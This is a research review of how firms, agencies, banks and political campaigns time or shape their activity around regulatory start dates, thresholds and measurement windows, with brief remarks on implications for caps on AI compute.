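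Without a start date, there is no before and after to compare, so the result depends on plots near woodpeckers being otherwise similar to plots far from them. That is doubtful, because the areas with many colonies are mostly in one region, the Sandhills, where land and timber markets may differ. The study used a single average timber price for the whole area and did not adjust for the distance to sawmills. Its main results also passed only one-sided significance tests, which are easier to pass than the usual two-sided tests. The number of colonies within five miles, where the threat should be greatest, had no significant effect, perhaps because some of those owners were already forbidden to cut. However, Daowei Zhang, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, separately found that owners near known or suspected habitat were more inclined to cut timber and to clear the whole stand.

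Announcements can cause the same behaviour much faster. In 2006 federal officials told residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, a small town in North Carolina, that they were mapping woodpecker habitat in the town. According to Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006), owners began applying for permission to cut as soon as they heard. The town had issued 368 felling permits since February when the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy published *More on ESA-Induced Habitat Loss*, which attributed most of them to fear of regulation. Lueck and Michael mention a newspaper report that when the state proposed tighter limits on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual yearly area in a few months. Neither case has a comparison group, but the jumps are too large and too sudden to be ordinary variation.

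Early felling is not offset later, as early truck sales are. An owner who cuts at 40 years and replants will probably cut at 40 again, so the trees never become old enough to make good nesting sites. Cutting early also costs the owner little, since southern pine grown purely for timber is most profitable at 30 to 35 years. It mainly harms the woodpeckers and owners who would have liked to keep an old forest.

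### Imports before the 2025 tariffs

The average US tariff on imports rose from 2.6% to 13% during 2025 (Amiti, Flanagan and colleagues, 2026, *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?*). Donald Trump had promised large increases before he won the November 2024 election, so importers had a few months to bring goods in before tariffs rose. With carrying costs of 10% a year for interest and storage, as in the earlier example, an increase of that size would justify holding durable goods for about a year.

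De Soyres, Gornemann and Machol (2025), in *Racing Against Tariffs*, found that many countries' exports to the United States surged in the first quarter of 2025 as importers bought ahead of tariffs. In several of these countries, the resulting rise in net exports accounted for a large share of the quarter's economic growth. In some, the economy would have shrunk without it because domestic spending was falling.

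A surge in exports shows that a rush took place, but not whether a later shortfall cancelled it out. That shortfall is unusually hard to isolate in this case because tariffs changed repeatedly during 2025, leaving no single date to measure from, and importers also changed suppliers. The St. Louis Fed's *The Shifting U.S. Import Landscape* compares 2025 with 2024 and shows purchases of computers and electronics moving from China to other parts of Asia, Mexico, Canada and the European Union. Furniture imports fell from all of these places, most of all from China. A drop in furniture imports from China after the tariffs may therefore reflect earlier stockpiling, a switch to another country or a lasting fall in demand.

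Researchers also disagree about how strong the incentive was. Importers often pay a lower tariff rate than the government announced, because some goods are exempt and buyers switch to suppliers with lower rates. Federal Reserve (2026) economists therefore divide the duties due on imports by the value of the goods, and *U.S. Import Tariffs in 2025* (Azzimonti and Titcomb, 2026) also starts from actual duty collections. But importers had to decide before they knew what they would pay, so announced rates may be a better guide to what they feared.

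In 2024 the US government announced higher tariffs on some Chinese goods about four months before they took effect on 27 September. The Kansas City Fed (2025) compared imports from China with a trend based on imports from other countries. In July, growth in imports of electric-vehicle batteries was more than 15 percentage points above that trend. This peak came two months after the announcement, roughly the time manufacturers needed to make and ship extra orders.

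In *Tariff Front-Running*, Carreras-Valle and Lee (2026) studied the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 using records of individual firms' imports. They found that imports and inventories began to rise a year before a tariff increase. Firms also bought more of the same products from countries that the tariff would not affect. If importers did the same in 2024, the Kansas City Fed's comparison group was rising too, so its method would understate the rush.

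### Notice, durability and who could act

| Case | Notice | What people brought forward | Who could act | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share options, 1992 | About eight weeks | A taxable profit, with nothing to store | Executives with options they were free to exercise | Fewer exercises in 1993 |
| Truck engines, 2007 | About six years | Trucks that run for many years | Mainly large haulage companies | A slump in sales, but lasting pollution |
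| Timber, 1984–90 | No date, only nearby woodpeckers as a warning | Felling, which removes habitat for decades | Owners of maturing pine | Fewer old stands |
| Imports, early 2025 | A few months | Goods of every kind, from perishable to durable | Importers whose suppliers could deliver in time | A fall mixed with changes of supplier |

Truck companies had six years' notice, about 40 times as much as the executives, but most estimates put their rush to buy in the last year or two, as the theory predicts. The minimum notice needed also varied, since an executive can exercise options in a day, whereas battery importers needed about two months.

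How long the goods last matters more for the harm a rush does. Executives who took their profits in 1992 saved some tax, and by 1994 that lost revenue was the only remaining effect of the shift. A truck built to the old standard keeps polluting for years after sales return to normal. A regulator who checks only whether a later drop in sales offset the rush will miss this. Trucks are also the most similar of the four to AI chips, since both are expensive equipment that large buyers order in bulk and use for years.

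Relatively few people and companies do most of the rushing. Option exercises were concentrated among the highest-paid executives, and an analyst quoted by Smith and Lockridge said that large haulage companies bought the most trucks early. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael, 1998), an early version of the woodpecker research, found that timber companies cut early while other private owners did not. Big operators have more to gain from planning ahead and usually have better access to money and advice.

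### Rushes that were small or absent

Published studies probably make rushes look more common and larger than they are. Journals prefer clear effects to null results, and researchers tend to pick cases where people are already talking about a rush. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins chose the 2007 truck standards because these were the most significant in 25 years. They found no comparably strong evidence of a rush around the rules of 1998, 2002 and 2010. Their working paper mentions this only in its conclusion, and the abstract of the published article leaves it out. Lueck and Michael likewise studied the years when the woodpecker rules were strictest. In a later draft, *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (2004), they found little sign of early felling in the 1990s. By then the government had halved the area that owners had to protect and had introduced agreements that shielded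 them from further restrictions if more birds arrived.

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins's finding of no rush before some truck rules is open to dispute. They found no similar increase before the 2002 rule, but Lam and Bausell (2007) found that truck production rose by 20–23% in the six months before it. Lam and Bausell did not study sales after the rule took effect, so their figures cannot show whether a later fall offset the increase. *2010 pre-buy won't be as robust* (Trailer/Body Builders, 2008) reported that the forecaster Kenny Vieth predicted a much weaker rush before the 2010 rule than in 2007, while NADA says that orders poured in during 2009.

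The consultancy ERM (2022) found no effect of early buying on truck manufacturing jobs around the rules of 2004, 2007, 2010 or 2014. Vieth dismissed the study as nonsense in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says 'No Evidence' of Truck Prebuys* (2022). Both may be partly right, because a factory can meet a few months of extra orders with overtime, so employment is a poor measure of a rush in sales.

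The 2024 tariff announcement that covered electric-vehicle batteries also covered steel and aluminium, but the Kansas City Fed found that imports of the two metals from China fell relative to imports from elsewhere. Importers of all three products had the same notice, so the difference must come from the goods, the buyers or the size of the tariff.

The cost of complying seems to explain much of the difference between the truck rules. The 2007 standards were the most expensive and required unfamiliar technology, while the other rules mostly relied on equipment that manufacturers already sold. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins expected no rush before the greenhouse gas standards for model years 2019 to 2027, even though the standards would raise truck prices considerably. The EPA had calculated that the new trucks would save enough fuel to repay the extra cost within a few years, so a haulier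 who bought early would have been worse off.

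## Statistical studies of behaviour inside a measurement window

After a rule takes effect, people can still adjust their behaviour to its measurement window. They may hurry to use up an allowance before it expires, temporarily reduce the measured quantity on the day it is measured, or stop just short of the limit. Each leaves a lump or a dip in the records. As with a rush before the start date, researchers measure it against an estimate of what would have happened without the rule.

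### Estimating bunching

Economists usually start by sorting cases into narrow bands and counting the cases in each. In a hypothetical example, businesses must start charging a tax once their yearly turnover passes a threshold, so economists count the businesses in each band of turnover. They then set aside the bands near the threshold, where they expect businesses to be reacting to it, and fit a smooth curve through the rest. They use the curve to estimate how many businesses would be in each omitted band if none were reacting to the threshold. Bunching is the excess of actual over expected businesses just below the threshold.

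| Turnover | Expected businesses | Actual businesses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2,000–£3,000 below the threshold | 510 | 540 | +30 |
| £1,000–£2,000 below | 500 | 600 | +100 |
| Up to £1,000 below | 490 | 760 | +270 |
| Up to £1,000 above | 480 | 280 | −200 |
| £1,000–£2,000 above | 470 | 340 | −130 |
| £2,000–£3,000 above | 460 | 390 | −70 |

There are 400 more businesses than expected below the threshold and 400 fewer above it. Since about 480 would normally have turnovers in the first £1,000 above, 400 is roughly the number expected in the first £830. If all businesses were alike, those that would have exceeded the threshold by less than £830 would keep their turnover below it, and the rest would carry on as usual. But 280 businesses are still in the first band above the threshold, so they are not all alike. Some don't mind the tax, or can't control their sales that closely.

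The calculation is like the comparison of early truck sales with the later slump, but it uses turnover instead of time. It depends just as much on the researcher's choices. If the researcher sets aside too few bands, the lump pulls the curve upwards and the estimate shrinks. People also favour round numbers, so a lump might appear at £80,000 even without a tax. A good check is whether the lump moves when the threshold does.

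### Spending before a budget expires

American federal agencies receive much of their money for a single fiscal year, which ends on 30 September, and generally lose whatever they have not committed by then. The budget is therefore a cap with a fixed window. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much on purchases in the last week of the year as in an average week before it. The last week accounted for almost 9% of the year's purchasing, compared with about 2% at an even pace.

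An agency has a sensible reason to behave like this. It can't predict emergencies, so it holds some money back, and if none occurs, officials spend the reserve on whatever they can still buy. The last purchases of the year should then be worth less than the earlier ones.

A jump in spending doesn't prove waste, since an office can reasonably buy its year's supply of printer paper in September. Congress also often passes budgets months late, which pushes contracts towards the end of the year. Liebman and Mahoney therefore looked at the quality ratings of information technology projects and found that those begun at the end of the year had substantially lower ratings, which stocking up on paper wouldn't explain. Officials may have chosen worse projects or drawn up good ones too hastily, but the deadline is a likely cause in both cases.

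The Department of Justice has special authority to carry unspent money into later years for information technology. Liebman and Mahoney found that its technology spending rose only slightly at year-end. This result covers one department and one kind of purchase, and the department may differ from others in ways unrelated to its budget rules. But the theory of permit banking would predict this result, because people have no reason to use up an allowance on something of little value if the allowance keeps its value.

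The same pressure could arise under a yearly cap on computation. A developer with unused FLOP in December would have a reason to run experiments it would otherwise skip, although a cap tight enough to matter might leave no FLOP unused.

### Banks on the last day of the year

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, introduced extra capital requirements for "global systemically important banks", or G-SIBs, whose failure would do the most damage. Capital is shareholder funding that can absorb losses. Each large bank gets a yearly score, in basis points (hundredths of a percent), that reflects its share of worldwide activity in areas such as cross-border lending and derivatives. A bank scoring 130 or more is a G-SIB and must hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets. The requirement rises by half a percentage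 point at each of 230, 330 and 430.

In the version of the score that most researchers have studied, 10 of the 12 indicators, carrying about 87% of the weight, measure the bank's position at the end of its financial year, so the measurement window for most of the score is a single day. A bank with €500 billion of risk-weighted assets must hold €2.5 billion less capital if it scores 229 instead of 230.

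Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019) estimated quarterly scores for 97 euro area banks from 2014 to 2017 in *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest*, to see what happens during the rest of the year. The scores of the eight G-SIBs fell by an average of 11.6 basis points in the last quarter and rebounded afterwards. The scores of banks too small to take part in the assessment fell by only 0.3 basis points. Among the banks that took part, those close to a threshold cut their scores by about 8 basis points more than the others.

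Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, studied 166 banks in the European Union using data up to early 2020. They estimated that G-SIBs' scores were on average 16 points lower at year-end than in the third quarter, and that some banks' scores fell by more than 70 points. They calculated that up to 13 banks escaped stricter requirements in at least one year. Three of these would have joined the G-SIB list, and the other ten would have faced a higher capital surcharge. In total, the banks avoided more than €31 billion in capital requirements.

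Ten of the 13 banks had at least one year in which they were above a threshold in the third quarter, below it at year-end and above it again by the end of March. The other three crossed on only one side of the year-end, so they may simply have been growing or shrinking. The total of 13 also depends on comparing estimated scores with official ones. It fell to nine when Garcia and colleagues used estimates for every quarter, and to five when they also assumed that activity worldwide dropped by 15% at year-end. That assumption matters because a score is a share of the world total, so a European bank's score falls less if American and Asian banks shrink at the same time. The drop in the average score is better established than the number of banks that benefited.

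Pliszka and Schlam (2025), in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, examined large international banks, including banks outside Europe, over eight years. Global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) cut their exposures at year-end by about twice as much as the other banks studied, then rebuilt them early the next year.

Banks might shrink in December for reasons unrelated to their scores. The ECB (2023) noted that demand for banks' services may fall at that time of year, and that several countries calculate bank levies from year-end figures. Some customers also adjust their own accounts then. These reasons don't easily explain why the dip is stronger near a threshold, since a levy doesn't depend on whether a bank's score is 225 or 180. Garcia and colleagues also found that some G-SIBs shrank no more than ordinary banks in the assessment. These G-SIBs already faced a national capital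 charge at least as high as the global one, so a lower global score would not have reduced their capital requirements.

The most thorough attempt to separate the causes is *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024). It covers 70 of the world's largest banks from 2010 to 2022, including several years before the extra charges took effect in 2016. It focuses on derivatives that banks negotiate directly with each other and with clients, such as interest-rate swaps, measured by notional amount, the sum on which the payments are calculated. Fifteen of the banks usually had scores just below a threshold. Before 2016, these banks and the other 55 had similar year-end dips of around 5%. By 2019 the dip among the fifteen had grown to more than 20%, while the dip among the others had stayed about the same.

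After adjusting for differences such as size and type of business, Naylor and colleagues estimated that being just below a threshold added 8 percentage points to the dip. They concluded that the capital charges caused about half of the overall year-end contraction in these derivatives, or roughly €30 trillion (about 5% of the world total).

The euro figure may be too high. Their formula adds the fall before year-end to the rise after it, then divides by the average of the quarters on either side. A bank that goes from 100 to 90 and back to 100 has shrunk by 10%, but the formula gives 20%. If they used the formula as printed, the true effect would be nearer €15 trillion. Their conclusion that the charges caused half of the contraction would stand, because the formula would double both the total contraction and the part caused by the charges. Naylor (2024) later gave a range of 3–5% of global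 activity.

The studies differ on which banks react most. Naylor and colleagues found the sharpest dips just below a threshold, among banks trying not to be moved up. Behn and colleagues found clearer evidence just above a threshold, among banks that could hope to move down, but their estimates for the two sides were similar in size and their sample was small. Naylor and colleagues suggest that a bank just above a threshold may not try to move down, because supervisors can use their judgement to return it to the higher category.

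Each bank's score is its share of a total, so a bank that shrinks for the day also raises every other bank's score. The Basel Committee has since moved towards using averages over the year. A limit on computing capacity would encourage the same behaviour if regulators checked it on one known day, especially because the leading developers rent most of their chips and might be able to rent fewer for a week.

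### British businesses below the VAT threshold

Unlike a bank, which can shrink for a day, a small business that wants to stay out of value added tax has to keep its sales down all year. In *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, Liu, Lockwood and colleagues (2021) used tax records for almost a million British companies between 2004 and 2015. The threshold rose from £58,000 to £81,000 in that period, so they grouped companies by their distance from each year's threshold and found a clear cluster just below it. Because the threshold kept moving, a preference for round numbers can't be the main explanation.

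A few pounds of extra sales could trigger a large VAT bill. Take a hairdresser with takings of £81,000 who can't raise prices without losing customers. At the 20% rate, one-sixth of those takings would be tax, so registering would cost £13,500 a year, less any tax the hairdresser could reclaim on supplies.

Even so, 43% of the companies below the threshold had registered voluntarily. A firm that makes parts for other businesses can charge VAT without losing sales, because its customers reclaim the tax, and registering lets it reclaim the tax on its own purchases. Liu and colleagues therefore predicted more bunching in trades that sell mainly to the public, buy few supplies and face strong competition. They found this pattern only among the companies least likely to register voluntarily, which is good evidence that the tax causes the bunching.

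The bunching is less sharp than in similar studies of other taxes. Companies that want to register dilute the bunching because they have no reason to avoid the threshold. The turnover figures also come from corporation tax records, which include exports and other sales that don't count towards the VAT threshold. A company that has deliberately stayed just below the threshold may therefore appear to be above it. Liu and colleagues treat their measure of bunching as a minimum for this reason.

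### What a rolling window prevents

The VAT test, like the pilots' 1,000-hour limit, applies to any twelve-month period, so a business can't avoid it by splitting a burst of sales between two calendar years.

Delaying an invoice doesn't achieve much either. If a shopfitter moves a bill from March to April, the total for the twelve months ending in March goes down. The next eleven monthly totals include the bill either way, and the total for the following March goes up. The shopfitter gains only a month and must delay another bill to gain the next. Under a forward-looking test, a business must also register if it expects to pass the threshold within the next thirty days, so one very large order can trigger registration before the month ends.

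Owners still have a reason to stay small under a rolling window. They can turn down work, close for August, take cash without recording it or divide the business between two companies. The lump that Liu and colleagues found under a rolling window shows that owners do at least some of these things. It is harder to tell how much timing the rolling window prevents, because their figures are annual and there were no British companies under a calendar-year test to compare with.

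Purchases older than the window also drop out of the total, even if the buyer is still using them. A buyer under a rolling twelve-month cap on purchases can therefore build up a stockpile over several years and keep all of it.

### Contracts priced below a tender threshold

Sometimes an official supplies the figure that determines whether a rule applies. Governments usually require open competition for large public contracts and allow simpler procedures for small ones. An official who wants to avoid a full tender can estimate a job's value at slightly under the threshold, or split the job into two contracts.

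Palguta and Pertold's *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (2017) studied a Czech reform that let officials choose which firms to invite to bid on contracts with an expected value below new thresholds. Expected values bunched just below those thresholds, and this manipulation was associated with a threefold increase in the probability that the winner was a company with anonymous owners.

Favouritism probably explains part of the bunching, because a wish to avoid paperwork wouldn't by itself favour companies that hide who owns them. Still, some officials may only have wanted to save themselves months of paperwork, and an anonymous owner isn't proof of corruption. Staying below the threshold is also easier for an official, who only has to enter a lower estimate, than for a hairdresser, who has to give up customers or hide their payments to stay below the VAT threshold. This fits Slemrod's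 finding that people change labels and dates more readily than they change what they do.

Splitting is harder to detect than a low estimate. If the threshold is 6 million and an official divides a 10 million building job into two contracts of 5 million, neither contract is close enough to the threshold to add to a lump there. An investigator would have to compare the contracts and notice that they cover the same building.

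### Motives and missing records

Bunching below a limit looks the same whether people did less or reported less. Liu and colleagues found some signs that companies understated their sales to avoid VAT, but could not tell how much of the bunching came from hidden sales and how much from sales that never took place. They mention a study by Best and colleagues (2015), which relied on a feature of Pakistan's minimum tax that few tax systems share. At one point in the tax schedule, companies had little reason to change their real activity but a strong reason to misreport it. Bunching at that point was large, which suggests evasion.

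Daily records can help researchers infer banks' motives. Naylor and colleagues describe work by Bassi and colleagues (2023) on repos, which are short-term loans secured on bonds or other securities. In the last four days of the year, G-SIBs close to a threshold cut the repos that would appear on their balance sheets but kept up those that would not. G-SIBs further from a threshold cut neither. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for that difference, but the comparison included only six banks.

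Quarterly records can also hide part of the behaviour. European banks' repo volumes fell by about 12.5% just before ordinary quarter-ends and by 25% at year-end. A researcher who compares the end of December with the end of September will underestimate the year-end dip, because volumes were also reduced in September.

Some activity never enters the records. Liu and colleagues' data leave out sole traders and partnerships that were below the VAT threshold and had not registered, although many small businesses take one of those forms. A café owner who takes £100,000 and reports £60,000 will look like the honest owner of a smaller café, too far from the threshold to show up as bunching. Finding no bunching is therefore weak evidence that people are obeying a limit, especially where they report their own figures and nobody checks them.

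## Campaign spending records from countries with regulated periods

Parties and campaign groups usually have to report their spending only once it starts to count towards a limit, so official returns are detailed for the regulated period but contain little about the months before it. The Electoral Commission, which regulates political finance in Britain, told the UK Parliament that it usually oversees parties and campaigners only during the regulated period. Most evidence about earlier activity comes from inquiries, court cases, news reports and companies that monitor television advertising.

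### Early purchases in British returns

British returns capture some early spending because purchases count by date of use. In *Regulating Election Finance* (2021), the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethical standards, illustrated this rule with a voter database. The party must report what it paid outside suppliers for data and what it spent on improving, storing and processing that data, even if it spent the money before the regulated period. If a supporter donates a dataset, the party reports what the dataset would normally have cost. A compute rule that worked this way would count training completed before the window opened if the developer used the model during the window.

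The weak point is staff time, which is exempt. If a party buys a dataset for £200,000 two years before an election, pays its own analysts £300,000 to match it with canvassing records, and uses the result only for that election, its return should include the £200,000 but not the salaries. The committee wanted to end this exemption, partly because that might reveal some of the unseen costs of data analysis. Ministers were reluctant, arguing in the UK government's *Government response to 'Regulating Election Finance'* (2021) that the change might discourage parties from keeping permanent staff, who help them engage with voters all year round. They did plan to make new parties declare assets and liabilities above £500 on registration. The committee had also wanted new parties to estimate what they had invested in data.

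Many contributors told the committee that campaigning is now permanent, and the committee had some sympathy with their view that regulated periods are a relic of an earlier age. Their testimony is good evidence that people in politics think early activity matters, but it didn't include figures for what parties spend before the regulated period opens.

### The snap election of 2017

On 18 April 2017, Prime Minister Theresa May announced a general election for 8 June. The regulated period for parties covers the 365 days up to polling day, so it had begun on 9 June 2016, two weeks before the EU referendum, and 313 days had already passed. No party could have rushed to spend before that start date, and the same was true of the snap election of December 2019.

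The rule also affected groups that had not been trying to influence an election. Elizabeth Chamberlain, then head of policy at NCVO, which represents charities, told the committee that charities had to look back over twelve months of work to see whether election law might cover any of it. They feared they were always in a regulated period. Cary Mitchell of the campaign group Best for Britain suggested starting the period when the election is announced, but acknowledged that candidates would be campaigning for a year or so before a scheduled vote.

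The snap elections had the opposite effect on individual candidates. A candidate normally has one spending limit for the "short campaign" after Parliament dissolves and another for the "long campaign", roughly the three months before dissolution. In 2017 and 2019 there was no long campaign, so less of a candidate's early local spending counted towards a candidate limit, while a year of the party's spending counted towards its national limit.

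Party totals cast some doubt on how much the national limit encourages parties to spend early. According to Spotlight on Corruption, which campaigns for lower limits, the Conservatives spent about £16 million and Labour £12 million on the 2019 election, when the limit was £19.5 million. In 2024 the Conservatives spent £24 million and Labour £30 million, under a limit of £34 million. A party that is £3.5 million below its cap doesn't need to move purchases outside the regulated period to stay under it. But it might have moved some anyway because it expected to come closer to the cap, or it might be below the cap only because it moved them. The returns don't show whether either of these happened.

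The old cap could still have limited Labour's spending, since £30 million would have exceeded it. But Labour was also far ahead in the polls in 2024, which makes it easier to raise money. Nobody could have planned the whole year around the £34 million limit, because the government introduced it late in 2023, after the regulated period for the July 2024 election had begun.

### The £9.3 million leaflet

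The 2016 referendum on membership of the European Union had a known date, so campaigners could anticipate its regulated period. According to the Electoral Commission, spending rules applied from 15 April until the vote on 23 June, and anyone who wanted to spend more than £10,000 had to register. The official campaign for each side could spend up to £7 million.

In the week before the period began, the government sent homes in England a 16-page leaflet explaining why it wanted the country to stay in the EU. The UK government's *Government responds to public desire for EU facts* gives the cost of the whole operation, which covered more than 27 million homes across the UK:

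| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Producing the leaflet | £458,500 |
| Printing and delivery | £5,947,436 |
| Website and digital promotion | £2,894,064 |
| Total | £9,300,000 |

The government probably did not time its leaflet to avoid the limits on campaign spending. English households received it between 11 and 13 April, just before spending began to count on 15 April, but households in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland received it in the week of 9 May, more than three weeks into the regulated period. The government said it chose the dates to avoid restrictions on official publicity before local and devolved elections.

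The more important date for the government was 27 May, when a separate rule began restricting official publications for the last 28 days before the referendum. Both deliveries of the leaflet came before that date, and a minister told the House of Commons that the leaflet was entirely lawful (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 11th April 2016*, 2016). The Electoral Commission had previously recommended that governments do no taxpayer-funded advertising at any time in the regulated period, according to IBTimes UK's *EU referendum*, but Parliament kept the restriction to 28 days.

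Before the Scottish independence referendum of September 2014, the UK government sent a mailing to two million Scottish households. Former minister Jack Straw said it broke the rules on official publicity. According to The Press and Journal's *Straw criticises party political flyer*, the government replied that it had sent the mailing on 23 June, before the restrictions began.

In *Lessons learned from the EU Referendum* (2017), the House of Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee called the decision to send the 2016 leaflet "inappropriate and counterproductive" and recommended extending the 28-day restriction to the full ten weeks. The longer restriction would have stopped the May delivery but not the English one, which arrived before the ten weeks started. Ministers rejected the criticism of the rule and called the existing arrangements "perfectly appropriate"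 in *The Government’s Response to the Electoral Commission’s Reports on the EU Referendum* (2017).

The referendum also shows that the records are uneven. Registered campaigners had to report donations and loans above £7,500 received from 1 February, so the public can see who was raising money ten weeks before spending counted, but not what they were buying. The Electoral Commission published copies of invoices and receipts for costs over £200 within the regulated period. However, campaigners had to give only a single total for what they spent during that period before registering. The Commission wanted those sums itemised too, because the rule might encourage campaigners to delay registration.

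### Canada's pre-election period in 2019

In December 2018 the Canadian Parliament passed a law that extended federal spending rules to the months before an election campaign. The next election was due in October 2019. From 30 June, "third parties", meaning groups and individuals other than parties and candidates, had to register once they spent more than $500 on political activities. Global News' *Unions, other third parties to reveal ad spending as federal election nears* (2019) puts their new limit at just over $1 million for the pre-election period, with a separate limit of about $500,000 for the election campaign. Third parties had about six months to plan between the law's passage and 30 June.

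Some groups advertised shortly before the new rules applied. In June, Engage Canada ran advertisements attacking the Conservatives during the NBA Finals, while Shaping Canada's Future ran others attacking the Liberal prime minister, Justin Trudeau. Unifor, the country's largest private-sector union, also paid for advertisements before 30 June. But the Toronto Raptors were playing in the finals for the first time, so advertisers had a good reason to buy airtime in June regardless of the election rules.

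The spending limits were also high compared with what groups had spent before. The United Steelworkers were the biggest direct spenders among third parties in the 2015 election, at about $432,000 over 78 days. The union could have spent more than twice as much in the new pre-election period alone. Unifor spent about $300,000 in 2015, though in 2019 its president promised to use its full allowance of $511,000 for the election campaign. For most groups, avoiding disclosure would be a more plausible reason to advertise early than avoiding the national limit. The limits within a single electoral district were much lower, at about $10,000 before the campaign and $5,000 during it. The Steelworkers complained that these limits made it hard to advertise in cities.

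Other groups did not rush to advertise before the new period. Friends of Canadian Broadcasting expected to run print advertisements "probably next week", which would have put them at or after its start. Mark Rowlinson of the Steelworkers questioned whether advertising in July and August was worth the money. The official returns do not show the total that groups spent before 30 June, because the new reporting duties began that day.

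### Quebec's first fixed election date

Quebec's provincial election of 1 October 2018 was its first with a date fixed in advance. Élections Québec, the province's electoral authority, found that parties launched their campaigns and put up signs earlier than usual, and that pre-election expenses had increased. Those expenses were not capped, because Quebec limits spending only after the election is called.

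The rise in early spending is hard to interpret. Élections Québec compared 2018 with 2014, when parties had little chance to run a long campaign because a minority government called the election 19 months after the previous one, with about a month's notice. The total expenses of the parties in the legislature also rose between the two elections, so some of the increase in early spending may be part of a general increase.

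Quebec's subsidy gives parties a reason not to spend early. Under certain conditions, the province refunds half of a party's election expenses, but it refunds nothing for goods and services used before the election is called. Advertising that would cost a party $100,000 a month before the campaign might cost it $50,000 during the campaign, after the refund. Parties that advertised early must have either thought the extra time was worth more than the refund or expected to reach their spending limit later.

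In Quebec, as in Britain, whether something counts as an election expense depends on when it is used. If a party pays for a website before the election is called and uses it during the campaign, the cost of designing it counts. Parties can therefore gain more by campaigning before the election is called than by stockpiling materials. Since 2022, Élections Québec has required parties to give more detail about pre-election expenses, which should make later elections easier to study. It has also recommended that third parties register and account for any such expenses.

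### Ontario's twelve-month limit and the Working Families ruling

Ontario went further than Quebec by limiting third-party advertising long before the official campaign. In 2017 it introduced a limit of $600,000 for the six months before the election period. In 2021 it extended this to twelve months without raising the limit, halving the average a group could spend to $50,000 a month. A group could also spend no more than $24,000 in any one electoral district. Parties had their own limit, which covered a shorter time.

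| Months before the election period | Third parties, 2017 rules | Third parties, 2021 rules | Political parties, 2021 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve to six | No limit | Part of the $600,000 limit for the year | No limit |
| Last six | $600,000 | Part of the same $600,000 | $1,000,000 |

The Working Families Coalition, a campaign group, challenged the law with several unions and individual citizens. They could not rely on freedom of expression, because Ontario had invoked the "notwithstanding clause", which lets a legislature override some rights in Canada's constitutional charter. The clause cannot override the right to vote, so they argued that the limit violated that right by stopping voters from hearing what they needed to make an informed choice.

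The first judge disagreed. According to York University's *The Right to Know* (2025), he found that groups could still reach voters cheaply through social media, blogs and print, and he relied on expert evidence that limits of six or twelve months would make elections fairer. The Ontario Court of Appeal reversed his decision because the government had not carefully tailored the spending limit. It also found that the judge had not established whether a group could run even a modest information campaign within that limit.

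In March 2025 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the appeal court's result by five votes to four. According to the court staff's plain-language summary, *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Working Families Coalition (Canada) Inc* (2025), a limit violates the right to vote if it gives some political actors a disproportionate voice. Justice Andromache Karakatsanis, writing for the majority, compared the rules for third parties with those for political parties. Political parties could advertise without limit for half the year and spend up to $1 million in the other half, so they could drown out everyone else while the legislature was still passing laws.

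The government could still have justified the law by showing that it restricted the right as little as reasonably possible, but the majority held that the government had not shown this. Expert evidence indicated that the earlier six-month limit would also have achieved the government's aim, and no other Canadian jurisdiction limited third-party advertising for more than five months before the official campaign.

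Chief Justice Richard Wagner and Justice Mary Moreau thought the limit left citizens a reasonable opportunity to speak and to hear others. Li describes their reasons in *Supreme Court concludes limits on third-party spending...*, written for a university centre that had intervened in the case. Third parties could use inexpensive media, and the law exempted editorials, columns and books. The two judges also observed that most election advertising appears close to the election, when political parties had a limit too. Justices Suzanne Côté and Malcolm Rowe dissented separately. They thought the right to vote belongs to individual citizens, and that the majority had used it to protect the expression of interest groups. In their view, that expression was a matter for the right to free speech, which had been overridden.

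The court did not find that anyone had moved advertising to avoid a limit, and it did not forbid long windows in general. The ruling matters most to lawmakers who want to lengthen a window to catch early activity. They may have to show that a shorter window would not work, and a court may object if the longer one applies only to some competitors. The Wagner dissent's point about timing both helps and weakens Ontario's case. If little election advertising happens more than six months before a vote, the parties gained less from their unrestricted months than the majority supposed, but Ontario also had less reason to extend the limit.

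In Britain, the Committee on Standards in Public Life wanted equal regulated periods for a different reason. A 2016 review by Lord Hodgson had proposed cutting the period for non-party campaigners from a year to four months. The committee feared that this would encourage attempts to get round the rules, since a party could benefit from a supposedly independent group's spending in the other eight months. It noted that in 2019 groups that seemed closely connected to parties had placed hundreds of thousands of social media advertisements.

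### Philippine candidates who are not yet candidates

In the Philippines, money a would-be candidate spends before the official campaign period does not count toward the spending limit, even if the person has already filed to run. The Supreme Court held in *Penera v. Comelec* that someone legally becomes a candidate only when that period begins. In effect, the ruling gave every politician the freedom to spend early that British "prospective" candidates once gained by delaying their nomination.

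The regulated campaign period for the Philippine Senate election of May 2013 began on 12 February. PCIJ, a Philippine investigative journalism organisation, used figures from the monitoring company Nielsen to examine television advertising in the previous three months. Two coalitions and fourteen people who later ran for the Senate had bought advertisements worth nearly 850 million pesos at the networks' published prices. Television executives had told PCIJ that agencies could pay as little as half those prices, so the true cost was probably between 425 million and 850 million pesos, or at least about 4.7 million pesos a day. Nancy Binay, a newcomer to politics, had the most airtime, with 260 spots totalling 130 minutes.

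These are the best figures from any of the countries for spending just before a limit applies, because Nielsen recorded the advertisements whether or not the law counted them. Ten of the twelve winners had advertised in those three months, compared with four of the 21 losers. This doesn't prove that the advertisements won them their seats, since well-funded candidates have other advantages that made them more likely to win anyway.

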